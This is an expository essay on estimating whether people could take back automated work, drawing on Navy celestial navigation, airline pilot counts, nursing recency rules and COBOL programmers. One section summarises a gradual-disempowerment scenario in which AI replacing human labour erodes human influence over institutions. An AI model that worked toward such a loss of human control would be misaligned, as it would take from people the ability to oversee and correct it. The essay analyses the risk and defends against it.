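# Practitioner counts and skill half-lives as tests of whether people can take back an automated function

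## How a society can lose the ability to do a task it has automated

A *delegated function* is a task that people used to perform and that a machine or AI system now performs for them. For some years after the change, the people who used to do the task are still around and could take it back if the machine failed. Then they retire or die, the schools that trained them drop the subject, and those who remain fall out of practice. At some point nobody could resume the work soon enough to matter. We can judge how near that point is from headcounts, age profiles, training capacity and rates of skill loss.

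### Star navigation in the US Navy

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant and working through tables. A skilled navigator can get within about a mile and a half. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could place a ship within feet, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, so the Navy's preference for GPS was understandable.

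The Navy let the practice of celestial navigation lapse before it stopped teaching it. In the mid-1990s it stopped inspecting ships for the skill and dropped it from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation, as a master chief recalled in Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. The Naval Academy at Annapolis, which had taught the subject for more than a century, cut the full course in 1998. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the officer training corps at civilian universities dropped it in 2000 and that the Academy removed what was left in 2006. All training in the fleet also ended in 2006. The Navy cut the teaching because young officers had to learn a complicated electronic chart system, and "we don't have infinite training time available", as the admiral in charge of Navy training said in Michigan Public's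 *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016).

Meanwhile, the people who had taught celestial navigation were dying. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, set up the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in contact with them, because he thought it would be hard to train many people in an emergency. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak and disbanded in 2002. Carraway, who was 88 when he spoke to AP, said "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

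Worried about jamming and cyber attack, the Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ship navigators in 2011 and to midshipmen in 2015. The Academy at first offered three hours of theory, too little to make anyone good with a sextant. When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position by the stars, two hesitantly raised their hands. But in February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in five days using star sights and paper charts. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) urged other ships to do the same. According to the navigators' account, quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Back to Basics* (2025), two people spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, with three to four hours of hand calculation. By 2026 the Navy had lengthened its course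 for ship navigators from five weeks to seven and was requiring ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean transits, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

The Navy recovered celestial navigation roughly thirty years after it began to give it up, with help it had not planned for. The Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, had never stopped teaching the skill, and an instructor there shared his materials with Annapolis. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* described how merchant marine cadets also helped sailors relearn the sextant. One ship's navigation department had kept teaching the method through on-the-job training, and the Academy still had its old sextants. Without the outside teachers, the Navy would have been working largely from textbooks.

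### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem before GPS was in general use. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

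Taking over an automated process requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so after a long spell of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

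Knowledge of the plant has a similar weakness. People recall most easily what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom instruction without practical exercises could replace this experience, since trainees would understand little of it and remember less. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day. Those plants were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills", and later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

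If she was right, the first years of automation are misleading. The machine does the routine work, veterans catch its failures, and the results look excellent partly because those veterans had training that the organisation no longer provides. She recommended that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, failing that, practise on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She added that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

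Her paper is five pages long and reports no new data. She could cite studies on the difference between practised and unpractised operators, but she offered the generational claim only as "some concern". Testing this prediction requires following a workforce for decades.

### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

Bainbridge's argument involves two separate losses. *Skill decay* is the decline in a person's performance when they stop using a skill. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because automation has removed the practice that builds it. The Navy had both problems. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, later an instructor at Annapolis, spent two weeks in 2004 learning to navigate by the stars, then navigated aboard a cruiser without ever needing a sextant, so what he had learnt could decay. Officers who joined during the decade without lessons never acquired the skill.

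In medicine, *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, between "deskilling" and "upskilling inhibition". On the second, Natali and colleagues worry that trainee doctors whose software keeps supplying the answer will miss the hard cases from which they would have learnt to diagnose. Their evidence was thin, as their systematic review found 22 articles, many of them interviews about attitudes, conceptual reviews or opinion pieces. They describe most existing accounts as speculative or fragmented.

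In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a mechanism for never-skilling in office work. They observe that people in many fields become experts by repeatedly doing narrow tasks, and that these tasks are the most likely to go to AI agents first. They propose that a system for allocating work should sometimes give people tasks that the AI would have done more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills, and should give junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability. This applies Bainbridge's idea of a hands-on period to office work and has the same weakness, because somebody has to accept slower work now for a benefit that may never be needed.

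Skill decay and never-skilling need different remedies. A lapsed practitioner usually relearns faster than a beginner learns, and the training time saved is called the *relearning savings*. If a beginner needs 100 hours and a lapsed practitioner needs 30, the savings are 70 hours. A person who never had the skill has no such savings and needs the whole course, as well as a teacher. Decay starts as soon as practice stops, while never-skilling spreads through an occupation only as fast as newcomers replace veterans.

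### Four quantities and what each is for

Anyone planning to take back a function needs to know how many *proficient practitioners* there are, meaning people who can currently perform it unaided and to the required standard. Hardly any official records contain that number, so it has to be worked out from four others.

| Quantity | Meaning | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner count | The number of people on record as belonging to an occupation or holding its licence, whether or not they still practise the task | How many people might be able to do this? |
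| Age profile | The spread of a workforce across ages | How many of them will leave, and when? |
| Training throughput | The number of new proficient practitioners that existing teachers and courses can produce in a year | How fast can others take their place? |
| Skill decay | Loss of performance in people who once had the skill and have not used it | How many of those on record could still do it today? |

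Each measure is easy to misread alone. A roster of Navy navigators in 2010 would not have revealed a problem, because the job kept its title while GPS found the position. The members of Carraway's foundation had real skill, and many had taught, but they were too old to sustain the group and no newcomers were replacing them. A training figure means little without knowing what skill the training produces. The Academy's three hours in 2015 reached every midshipman in the class but would have added nobody to the count of proficient practitioners.

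Some regulators try to keep the practitioner count and the proficient count close together with a *recency of practice* rule, which requires licence holders to have done the work within a set period if they want to keep doing it. The Navy's order about open-ocean transits has a similar purpose, but it applies to ships and does not specify which sailors get the practice. The four quantities can be combined to estimate a *recovery time*, which is how long it would take to restore the required number of proficient practitioners through refresher training, new training or both.

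### Two meanings of "half-life"

*Skill half-life*, the usual unit of skill decay, has another meaning, but here it is the period of disuse after which half of the performance gained in training has been lost. Suppose people score 20 on a test before training and 80 after it. The gain is 60 points, so the half-life is the time without practice that it takes for the average score to fall to 50. Only the gain is counted because people had part of the 80 before training and would keep it however long they went without practice. The half-life depends on the task and the test, and it does not determine how quickly the rest of the gain is lost. If the loss were exponential, the score would fall to 35 after a second half-life, but measured forgetting does not have to follow that curve.

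Management writers also use "skill half-life" to mean the time a skill takes to lose half its value in the labour market. That value depends on employers and technology, and can change regardless of how well people retain the skill. Sextant navigation lost most of its market value within a few years of GPS becoming usable, but a navigator who kept practising could have been as good as ever. A skill can also keep its market value while staff who no longer practise it get worse at it. A short market half-life gives people a reason to stop learning a skill, but it doesn't show how long those who learnt it could still do it, so such figures don't belong in an estimate of recovery time.

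### Two meanings of "irreversible"

A loss is *absolutely* irreversible if nobody can ever relearn the task, and *practically* irreversible if people could relearn it, but not within the time allowed. The practical sense is the useful one, so *irreversible loss* here means that there is no available way to restore enough proficient practitioners within the time allowed.

Hardly any ability would count as lost in the absolute sense. As long as books, tools or the physical problem survive, someone patient enough might work out the method again, and no one can show that they never will. The absolute sense is also of little help to someone who has to make a decision. If a ship had lost GPS in the mid-Pacific in 2010 with nobody aboard who could take a star sight, the crew would have needed the skill within days, and the Navy's ability to rebuild its courses over the following decade would not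 have helped them.

Anyone using the practical sense of "irreversible" has to state how many people are enough, to what standard, and by when, because the verdict depends on these choices. In 2010 the same fleet had lost the function if it had to be restored within a week, but not if ten years were allowed. The verdict also depends on whose resources count as available. The Navy by itself was in a worse position than the United States, which still had the instructors at Kings Point. A loss that is repairable with time can still be called irreversible if the repair would come too late to prevent the harm, and the timing of that harm usually doesn't depend on how long the repair takes.

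### Why the question has reached AI governance

In most of the cases so far, a machine took over one task and left people a wider job around it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what follows if AI takes over most kinds of work without any sudden seizure of power. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, and firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. This need gives people influence that nobody had to design, and it weakens as AI replaces their labour. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, by which they mean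 a permanent loss, a stronger claim than practical irreversibility.

There is little direct evidence for the second reason, which they concede is hard to see because no one has lived without it. Their nearest comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it depends less on taxing its citizens and can become less answerable to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also disputes their premises, pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

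People's ability to resume automated work matters whether or not AI systems fail. If the systems fail or a government has to switch them off, somebody must do the work they were doing. Even if they never fail, people can credibly refuse to keep using them only if they could do the work themselves. That ability does not guarantee influence, since an institution may have little interest in workers who could do a job that software does for a fraction of the price.

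Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure disempowerment and for research on the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised. The economic indicators they suggest, such as labour's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, track who does the work now, but not who else could do it. Tracking that is pressing because of a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop paying to learn a task once they expect a machine to take it over, before the machine is ready. The number of people trained each year can then collapse while the practitioner count barely moves, because it consists of people who trained years earlier.

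## Counting the people who can still do the work

A steady practitioner count is weak evidence that people could take a task back, partly because most occupations have several counts, which can differ widely. In United States airline flying, for example, the government licenses every pilot, employers report how many they employ, and automation now does much of what pilots once did by hand. The delegated function here is flying an airliner manually, with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that calculates which control movements the pilot should make.

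### One occupation, several counts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes licence totals every year. Ryan's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025* gives the totals for the end of 2025. AFM's *FAA 2025 Data Shows US Student Pilot Population Hits 370,286* (2026) gives the number of pilots with an instrument rating, which permits flying in cloud. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), from the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, counts the holders of the top licence who are young enough to fly for an airline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers to estimate how many people work as pilots.

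| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active pilots of every kind, including students | 887,519 (2025) | Ryan |
| Pilots with an instrument rating | 355,473 (2025) | AFM |
| Holders of an airline transport pilot certificate, the top licence | 181,742 (2025) | Ryan |
| Holders of that certificate who are under 65, the airline retirement age | 158,311 (2024) | GAO |
| Airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers employed in air transportation | 91,010 (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
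| Airline pilots who regularly practise flying with all the automation off | No count | |
| Airline pilots who could fly that way to the required standard today | No count | |

Each group is roughly a subset of the one above it. About twice as many people hold the top licence as work in the airline jobs that require it. Nobody counts the last two groups, which matter most to anyone who wants to take the function back.

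*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) includes a survey of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots that gives a hint about the first of these two. To keep their skills sharp, eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left the flight director on. Only two at least sometimes flew with everything off. The 16 were volunteers who all flew the same type of aircraft, so they don't represent airline pilots in general. Even if they had been a random sample, two out of 16 would be compatible with a share of about 2% to 38% of all airline pilots, or roughly 1,400 to 35,000 people.

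The number of people who can teach the skill needs a separate count, because a good practitioner may not be able to teach and someone who can teach may have left the job. AFM's *US Flight Training Sector Data Report Reveals Record Student Growth* (2026) covers a training company's review of FAA data, which found 145,538 active certified flight instructors in 2025. That is more than one for every airline pilot, but an instructor's certificate covers teaching beginners in light aircraft, and the total doesn't show how many instructors have ever flown an airliner, let alone by hand.

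Most occupations have no licence, so their widest count is usually the number of people with the job title. That count excludes a programmer who has become a manager but can still program.

### Errors in the data

Licence registers tend to count too many people. An "active" airman in FAA's *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* is someone with a certificate and a valid medical certificate, whether or not that person flies. GAO could not tell from the data whether the 158,311 qualified pilots were flying at all. Some could have been in the armed forces, working for foreign airlines or doing unrelated jobs, but GAO could not determine how many. Totals can also mislead because they include student pilots, who accounted for three-quarters of the increase of nearly 196,000 active pilots between 2020 and 2025.

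A register can also leave out useful people because it follows the rules for normal times. At the end of 2024, roughly 21,000 people aged 65 or over held the top pilot licence and a valid medical certificate. They are not allowed to fly for scheduled US airlines, but a government trying to restore manual flying in an emergency might want their help, particularly as instructors.

Employer surveys miss people who have the skill but currently do other work. A pilot who left the cockpit for an office job last year would be missing from the survey, but would be among the first people to call. The total also depends on how statisticians define the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 155,400 jobs in 2024 for airline and commercial pilots together, a category that includes much flying outside the airlines. Administrative reports from employers have gaps too. Regional airlines must report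 their staff to the Department of Transportation only if they operate aircraft above a certain size, and 12 did so in 2024.

Trade bodies often hold the only figures on hiring and training, and these figures are the patchiest. GAO took its airline hiring figures from a careers consultancy, which counts a pilot twice if two airlines hired that pilot in the same year. The consultancy puts this double counting at no more than 15%. For student numbers, GAO used a university aviation association, which collected nothing for 2023 because a storm had hit its premises. Between 2017 and 2024, 118 flying schools reported to the association at least once, but only 31 reported in both the first and last years, so the 67% growth in enrolment that GAO reports is growth at those 31 schools.

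None of these sources was designed to measure unaided skill. Their errors also run in different directions, so agreement between two of them would not be very reassuring.

### Recency rules

Recency-of-practice rules are the nearest thing to a legal definition of a lapsed skill.

*Recent flight experience*, a US rule for pilots in the online federal code (eCFR), sets different thresholds for different tasks. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, alone at the controls and in the same kind of aircraft. To carry them at night, the pilot must have made three of each at night. A pilot who has lapsed can fly without passengers to make the missing landings. To fly in cloud or poor visibility, a pilot must have performed six instrument approaches in the previous six months, along with holding patterns and course tracking. A pilot who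 has lapsed on this requirement for more than six months must pass a proficiency check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person. Airline pilots on duty have different recency rules.

These rules don't necessarily preserve manual skill. In 2015, FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51* ruled that, for logging flight time, using an autopilot is "the equivalent of manipulating the controls". A lawyer for a pilots' association reasoned in AOPA's *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged* that an approach flown on autopilot would probably count towards the required six as well. If so, a pilot can remain legally current for instrument flight without flying a single approach by hand, and the number of "current" pilots is a poor measure of how many could manage without the autopilot.

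Health regulators mostly count hours. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Return to practice standards* (2019) require British nurses to have practised for 450 hours in the past three years, or 750 in the past five, to rejoin the register. Those with too few hours must complete an approved course or pass a test of competence. The courses take three to 12 months, according to RCNi's *Return to practice*.

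Australian nurses currently need 450 hours of practice in five years. Ahpra, the national health regulator, circulated a draft *Registration standard* (2026) for 14 professions that would change this to 450 hours in three years or 150 in the past year. Under the draft, a board would look at each lapsed practitioner's history and could require further training, supervised work or an examination. The definition of practice includes management, research and policy work, so a nurse who has spent years in an office without treating a patient can meet the standard. Clinical and non-clinical hours already count equally, according to an information sheet from the nurses' union ANMF. Nurses declare their own compliance and, according to the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Fact sheet*, need to produce evidence only if the board selects them for audit.

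Requirements for doctors vary just as much. British Columbia requires 960 hours over three years and Ontario requires practice within the past two years, according to the limbic's *Board proposes new test for doctors returning to practice*. The minimum averages 90 hours a year for an Australian nurse, 150 for a British nurse on the three-year rule and 320 for a doctor in British Columbia.

There is little research on which of these figures is right. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023), a systematic review from Ahpra and La Trobe University, found 12 studies published between 2015 and April 2022 that met its criteria, most of moderate quality. Nearly all measured how well people in active practice, often trainees, retained a skill after a course. Only one dealt specifically with performance after time away.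 It was a survey of British eye surgeons about how they had managed after an eight-month pause in routine operations during the pandemic. About 29% reported difficulties, but the study did not test their performance.

Main and Anderson found no agreement on how long a practitioner can be away before needing an assessment. The only objective evidence they could trace for a minimum number of hours was an unpublished 1994 study of Texas nurses, which linked absences of more than four years to a higher risk of errors leading to disciplinary action. Because the study concerns years away, it does not directly support any figure for hours. They suggested comparing complaints against practitioners who had returned after one, three and five years, which regulators could do with records they already hold.

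The nurses' union, ANMF (2026), opposes the stricter Australian proposal because, it says, the proposal has no clear evidence base. The same is true of the 450 hours in five years that the union wants to keep. The thresholds are administrative judgements about acceptable risk, and someone who just meets one may be no more capable than someone who just misses it. They are still useful for counting, because a register that removes people who have not practised for five years gives a more accurate count than one that keeps them for life.

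### How many people the work needs

Even a perfect count of proficient practitioners means little until someone works out how many the function needs. Three hundred people might be plenty for one task and hopeless for another. A rough estimate of the required headcount is

required headcount = (units of work per year × hours per unit by hand) ÷ hours one person can give per year

Suppose an office uses software to handle 120,000 insurance claims a year, and a person needs two hours to handle one without it. Handling them all by hand would take 240,000 hours. If each claims handler can spend 1,500 hours a year on claims, the office needs 160 handlers. With 100 proficient handlers, it could cover 62.5% of the work.

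The number of staff before automation is usually a bad substitute for this calculation. Automation tends to increase the amount of work, sometimes beyond what any human workforce could do. If the office's claims have doubled since the software arrived, it needs 320 people, even though 160 were once enough. The required headcount can also fall if planners decide that only some of the work is essential. If the office could postpone three-quarters of its original 120,000 claims, it would need 40 handlers.

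Manual work can also take more people than one would expect from its routine output. On the USS Essex, two people navigated by the stars, working 18-hour days. Fifty ships doing the same would need at least 100 navigators, and more on voyages longer than five days, because nobody can work those hours for long.

The airlines had a shortage of this kind in 2022, when one large US carrier withdrew regional flights from 29 airports. GAO found that the number of people qualified to fly for an airline rose from 144,557 in 2017 to 158,311 in 2024, with most of the increase coming from 2021 onwards. But the regional airlines lacked captains. The big carriers had offered pilots early retirement during the pandemic, then hired replacements from the regional airlines when passengers returned. The regional airlines could recruit first officers from flight schools, but a captain needs another 1,000 hours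 of particular kinds of flying. The regional airlines had too few crews to operate all their aircraft, so their first officers built up those hours slowly.

Employment figures would not have revealed the problem, because they counted captains and first officers together. The regional airlines that report to the government had 15,334 pilots in 2022, at the height of the shortage, and 15,216 in 2024, when it was easing. By 2025 the airlines that GAO asked said that pilot numbers no longer limited their schedules. Small airports also lost flights because costs had been rising and travellers had been choosing to drive for two decades.

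### Knowledge held by a few people

The formula treats practitioners as interchangeable, but often they aren't, because skill in one part of an occupation doesn't guarantee skill in another. The US rule on landings applies separately to each type of aircraft that requires its own rating, so recent practice in one type of airliner doesn't make a pilot current in another. In Britain, someone registered as both a nurse and a midwife needs 900 hours of practice, 450 in each role.

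The problem is worse where a task depends on knowledge of one system, such as an old chemical plant or a company's payroll software. General training isn't enough there, because people also need to know why the system has its peculiarities and what happened when someone last tried to change it. Software engineers use the term "bus factor" for the number of people whose loss would leave a project with nobody who understands it. A firm with 200 programmers may have a bus factor of two for its payroll system.

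A firm's total headcount can stay high while one of its systems loses everyone who understands it. Suppose a firm has 50 systems, each understood by two specialists who work on nothing else, and each specialist has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. On average, the firm would lose ten of its 100 specialists that year. Any one system has a 1% chance of losing both of its specialists, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the 50 is about 40%. In practice the risk may be higher, because colleagues of a similar age often retire around the same time and a reorganisation can remove a whole team.

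To find such weak points, an organisation has to count by system. For each system, it can list the people who have repaired or operated it unaided within some recent period, then look at the shortest lists. When only a few people have the knowledge, an organisation can sometimes get help from outside. The Kings Point instructor's materials were useful at Annapolis because star navigation works the same way on every ship. This kind of help isn't available for knowledge that applies to only one system.

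### Testing people instead of counting them

The direct way to learn whether people can do a task unaided is to remove the automation and watch them. Casner and colleagues tested their 16 pilots this way in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out routine jobs on request but offered no advice. The researchers varied how much automation each pilot could use and scored how well they kept to the assigned course, height and speed. They also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. The pilots' handling of the controls held up better than their navigation and fault-finding, and a licence register could not have shown this difference.

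Testing of this quality takes about five hours per pilot. Testing all 91,010 airline pilots would take some 455,000 hours, enough to occupy 62 simulators for 20 hours a day for a year. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the total. It would take 2,000 hours, or 100 days on one simulator at 20 hours a day, and would give the proportion who pass to within about five percentage points. The harder part is getting a random sample, since employers and unions may not welcome the results.

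In health care, assessments of returning doctors show how far a count of qualified people can overstate the number who are ready to work. Main and Anderson describe a 2010 American study of 62 doctors who were assessed before returning to practice. Fifteen of them (24%) were ready with little or no further education, 43 needed a structured course, and four needed to go back into residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. A count based on qualifications would have included all 62. Doctors who enter an assessment programme may not be typical of those who have stopped work, so the 24% should not be applied to lapsed doctors in general.

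Britain's test of competence for nurses could provide better evidence, because it runs all year and has a fixed standard. It has a computer-based theory test and a practical examination. Between January and March 2026, 3,009 candidates took the practical examination and 78% passed, according to NMC's *CBT pass rates 2026* (2026). But the candidates include both nurses who trained overseas and people rejoining the register after a long absence, according to the University of Northampton's *A milestone figure* (2026), and the pass rate combines the two groups. A separate pass rate for returning nurses would give a regular measure of how many lapsed practitioners can still meet the standard.

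A test has limits too, because it measures performance on one day, under observation, on problems the examiners thought of. A pilot who copes for five hours might not cope for a month, and a nurse who passes may not want to return. Results also go out of date. The NMC accepts a pass for up to five years, so someone could join the register based on a skill they last demonstrated in 2021.

Counting and testing work best together. Suppose a register lists 10,000 people and examiners test a random 400 of them. If 30% pass, about 3,000 people on the register could do the work today, give or take 450. Refusals could easily cause a larger error, because people who suspect they have lost the skill have good reason to avoid the test. Treating every refusal as a failure gives a cautious estimate, which is safer to compare with the required headcount.

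## Age profiles and retirement: the case of COBOL programmers

Planners can use an age profile to project from one year's headcount to the next ten or twenty years, if they also know how many people are joining.

### Projecting a headcount from ages

Suppose an occupation has 4,000 people with ages spread evenly from 25 to 65, so there are 100 of each age. Every year 100 recruits join at 25 and 100 people retire at 65, and the average age stays at 45. If recruitment stops, 100 people still retire each year, and after ten years everyone left is between 35 and 65. The workforce has then shrunk to 3,000 people, 75% of its original size, and the average age has risen to 50.

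| Years since recruitment stopped | People left | Average age | Share retiring in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 50 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 55 | 5% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 60 | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | | |

A high average age alone doesn't prove that an occupation is dying out. If 100 people a year enter an occupation at 50, after a career elsewhere, and leave at 65, it has a steady 1,500 members with an average age of 57.5. An occupation that 100 people a year used to enter at 25 and leave at 65 also has 1,500 members, with the same average age, 25 years after it stops recruiting. In that year the two have the same headcount, age profile and number of retirements, so only their recruitment figures distinguish them. Fifteen years later, the first still has 1,500 members, while the second has none.

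An average age can also hide imminent retirements. A team of ten 45-year-olds has the same average age as a team of five 30-year-olds and five 60-year-olds, but the second team will lose half its members within five years if they retire at 65.

For a real workforce the sum is

headcount next year = headcount this year − retirements − other leavers + recruits

Analysts usually project practitioner numbers separately for each age group, because people of 30 and people of 60 leave at different rates. The retirement age is the least reliable input. A sales director quoted in IT World Canada's *Brain drain* said that a weak economy had given employers a "hall pass", since fewer of their staff wanted to retire. Employers also pay people to stay. Postponed retirements keep the headcount up for a few years, but then several years' worth of people may retire at about the same time.

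### What still runs on COBOL

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business records and transactions. It dates from 1959, and its designers wanted it to be easy to read. According to Data Center Knowledge, about 95% of COBOL runs on mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use to process transactions in bulk.

The automated functions here are clerical, such as calculating pay, taxes and benefits. Clerks once did this work by hand, but few large organisations could go back to that at today's volumes. People still maintain the programs, so the number of COBOL programmers indicates whether anyone can repair or change them, but not whether anyone could do the clerical work without them.

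The US government has some of the oldest COBOL systems. For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies which three systems they each most needed to replace. It scored the 69 systems they named on age, running costs, security and other attributes, and picked the 11 worst. These are between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated programming languages. The two Treasury systems on the list process taxes and are written in COBOL and assembly language, whose commands closely match the processor's own instructions. They are 59 and 51 years old, but their oldest hardware is a year old or less, so the Treasury has kept replacing the computers but not the programs.

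GAO says that fewer and fewer people can support languages such as COBOL, but it does not give a headcount. It found that agencies had trouble hiring these people and sometimes paid a premium for them. The premium shows that skilled people are scarce at ordinary government pay, but others may be willing to work for more.

The programmers are needed only until the programs are replaced, but that could take a long time. GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had replaced three of them. The latest completion date that any agency gave for the rest was the end of fiscal year 2035. By then, everyone who was over 56 in 2026 will be over 65.

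### The appeals of April 2020

In early April 2020, as the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, New Jersey governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The state's unemployment benefits system was more than 40 years old, and claims had risen by 1,600% in the first week of the crisis, according to 94.3 The Point's *Remember COBOL?*. The governor of Kansas also complained about COBOL, and Connecticut said it was struggling with a 40-year-old system, according to Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. Much of the press concluded that hardly anyone who knew the language was still alive.

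The main problem was the websites. Bill Hinshaw runs COBOL Cowboys, a firm that hires out mostly older freelance programmers, and was in contact with New Jersey at the start of the crisis. He told Communications of the ACM that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it, but the web pages where people applied could not handle the traffic. He saw the same fault in other states. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) reached a similar conclusion and reported that New Jersey ultimately hired no COBOL developers. Ad Hoc builds government websites, so it had an interest in blaming the old ones. Hinshaw had an interest in defending COBOL, but he also supplies COBOL programmers and would have gained from a shortage.

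Others blamed poor maintenance. *Legacy Attitudes* (2021), from Nebraska's Office of the CIO, argued that states had neglected their systems for years and then blamed the language. Cameron Seay, who teaches COBOL at East Carolina University, also thought New Jersey had not maintained its system properly. Poor maintenance doesn't entirely rule out a shortage of programmers, because a state that can't hire enough of them may put off the work.

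Some 3,000 people applied to help New Jersey, and later that month state officials told NPR that the state was "sufficiently staffed on COBOL", according to Michigan Public (2020). Nobody tested how many of the 3,000 could have safely changed the state's programs. Hinshaw told AARP that his firm had received 350 résumés from experienced COBOL programmers in recent years. A retired Social Security Administration programmer told TechTarget that he had looked into helping New Jersey but declined because the state wanted volunteers and he wanted to be paid.

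There was a reserve of COBOL programmers that no employment survey would have counted, but the state needed to offer them pay and remote access. Seay told Data Center Knowledge that the shortage was a myth, though he expected a real one within 10 to 15 years because hardly any universities teach the language. One of the 17 campuses in North Carolina's state system offered it.

### Where the usual figures come from

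Articles about COBOL often give the average programmer's age as 58 and add that about a tenth retire each year. Both figures appear in TechChannel's *Closing the COBOL Programming Skills Gap*, which is probably where they began. The article gives no source for them, and its authors' firm sells a 12-week COBOL course. 94.3 The Point quoted the same text and attributed it to an IBM Systems post from October 2019.

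Later publications attributed the figures to more authoritative sources. Fujitsu's *What's the future for COBOL?* (May 2020) credited them to IBM. By 2026 Hypercubic, a company that sells AI tools for mainframes, credited them to a "mainframe workforce researcher". The original article had also forecast 84,000 unfilled mainframe jobs by 2020. Hypercubic repeats that number as an estimate from a December 2024 report.

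Even if the figures were right, they would not prove that the occupation was dying out. If no one were joining and a tenth of the workforce retired in a year, as in the bottom rows of the table, the last COBOL programmer would retire about ten years later, around 2029. But an occupation that people enter at 51 and leave at 65 would also have an average age of 58, and it could continue indefinitely with about 7% of its members retiring each year.

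Another estimate of the average age comes from *Legacies*, a Red Hat podcast episode whose presenter asked industry experts. Most of them said 53. A survey of 357 IT professionals by the trade magazine Computerworld, reported by IT World Canada, is better evidence. Half said the average age of their COBOL staff was 45 or older, and 22% said it was 55 or older. These were readers' guesses about their own departments.

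The survey, which Fujitsu dates to 2014, is hard to reconcile with an average age of 58 in 2019. When nobody joins a workforce and only the oldest leave, the average age rises by at most one year per year, so a department with an average of 45 in 2014 would have reached at most 50 by 2019. The overall average could be 58 only if many younger programmers had left or the oldest departments had been far bigger than the rest.

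Predictions that COBOL programmers are about to disappear are also much older than the 2019 article. In May 2001, eWeek's *From the Dustbin, Cobol Rises* described many of them as close to retiring or dying. Anyone who was 60 that year would now be 85. A COBOL programmer who is 60 now was 35 then, and either was already in the occupation or joined it later.

Estimates of the total number of COBOL programmers are no more reliable. The common figure of two million worldwide goes back at least to estimates for 2002 by the research firm Gartner, quoted in Mainframe Tutor's *How widely used is COBOL* (2009). Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* cites Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL software, for the same number of people working with the language, but suggests that few of them may write code. Cobsolete, a blog hostile to COBOL, updated the figure by starting with two million in 2000 and assuming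 that 5% leave and 15,000 join each year, which gave roughly one million for 2020. At those rates, the headcount would eventually level off at 300,000, where departures would equal arrivals, but any error in the original two million carries over into the 2020 estimate.

Estimates of the amount of COBOL code, which affects how many programmers the world needs, are also doubtful. Gartner estimated in 1997 that there were 240 billion lines. The TechChannel article gave the same total 22 years later, but also claimed that programmers added five billion lines a year. These figures could all be right only if organisations had scrapped about 110 billion lines over those 22 years. Hypercubic still cited 240 billion in 2026.

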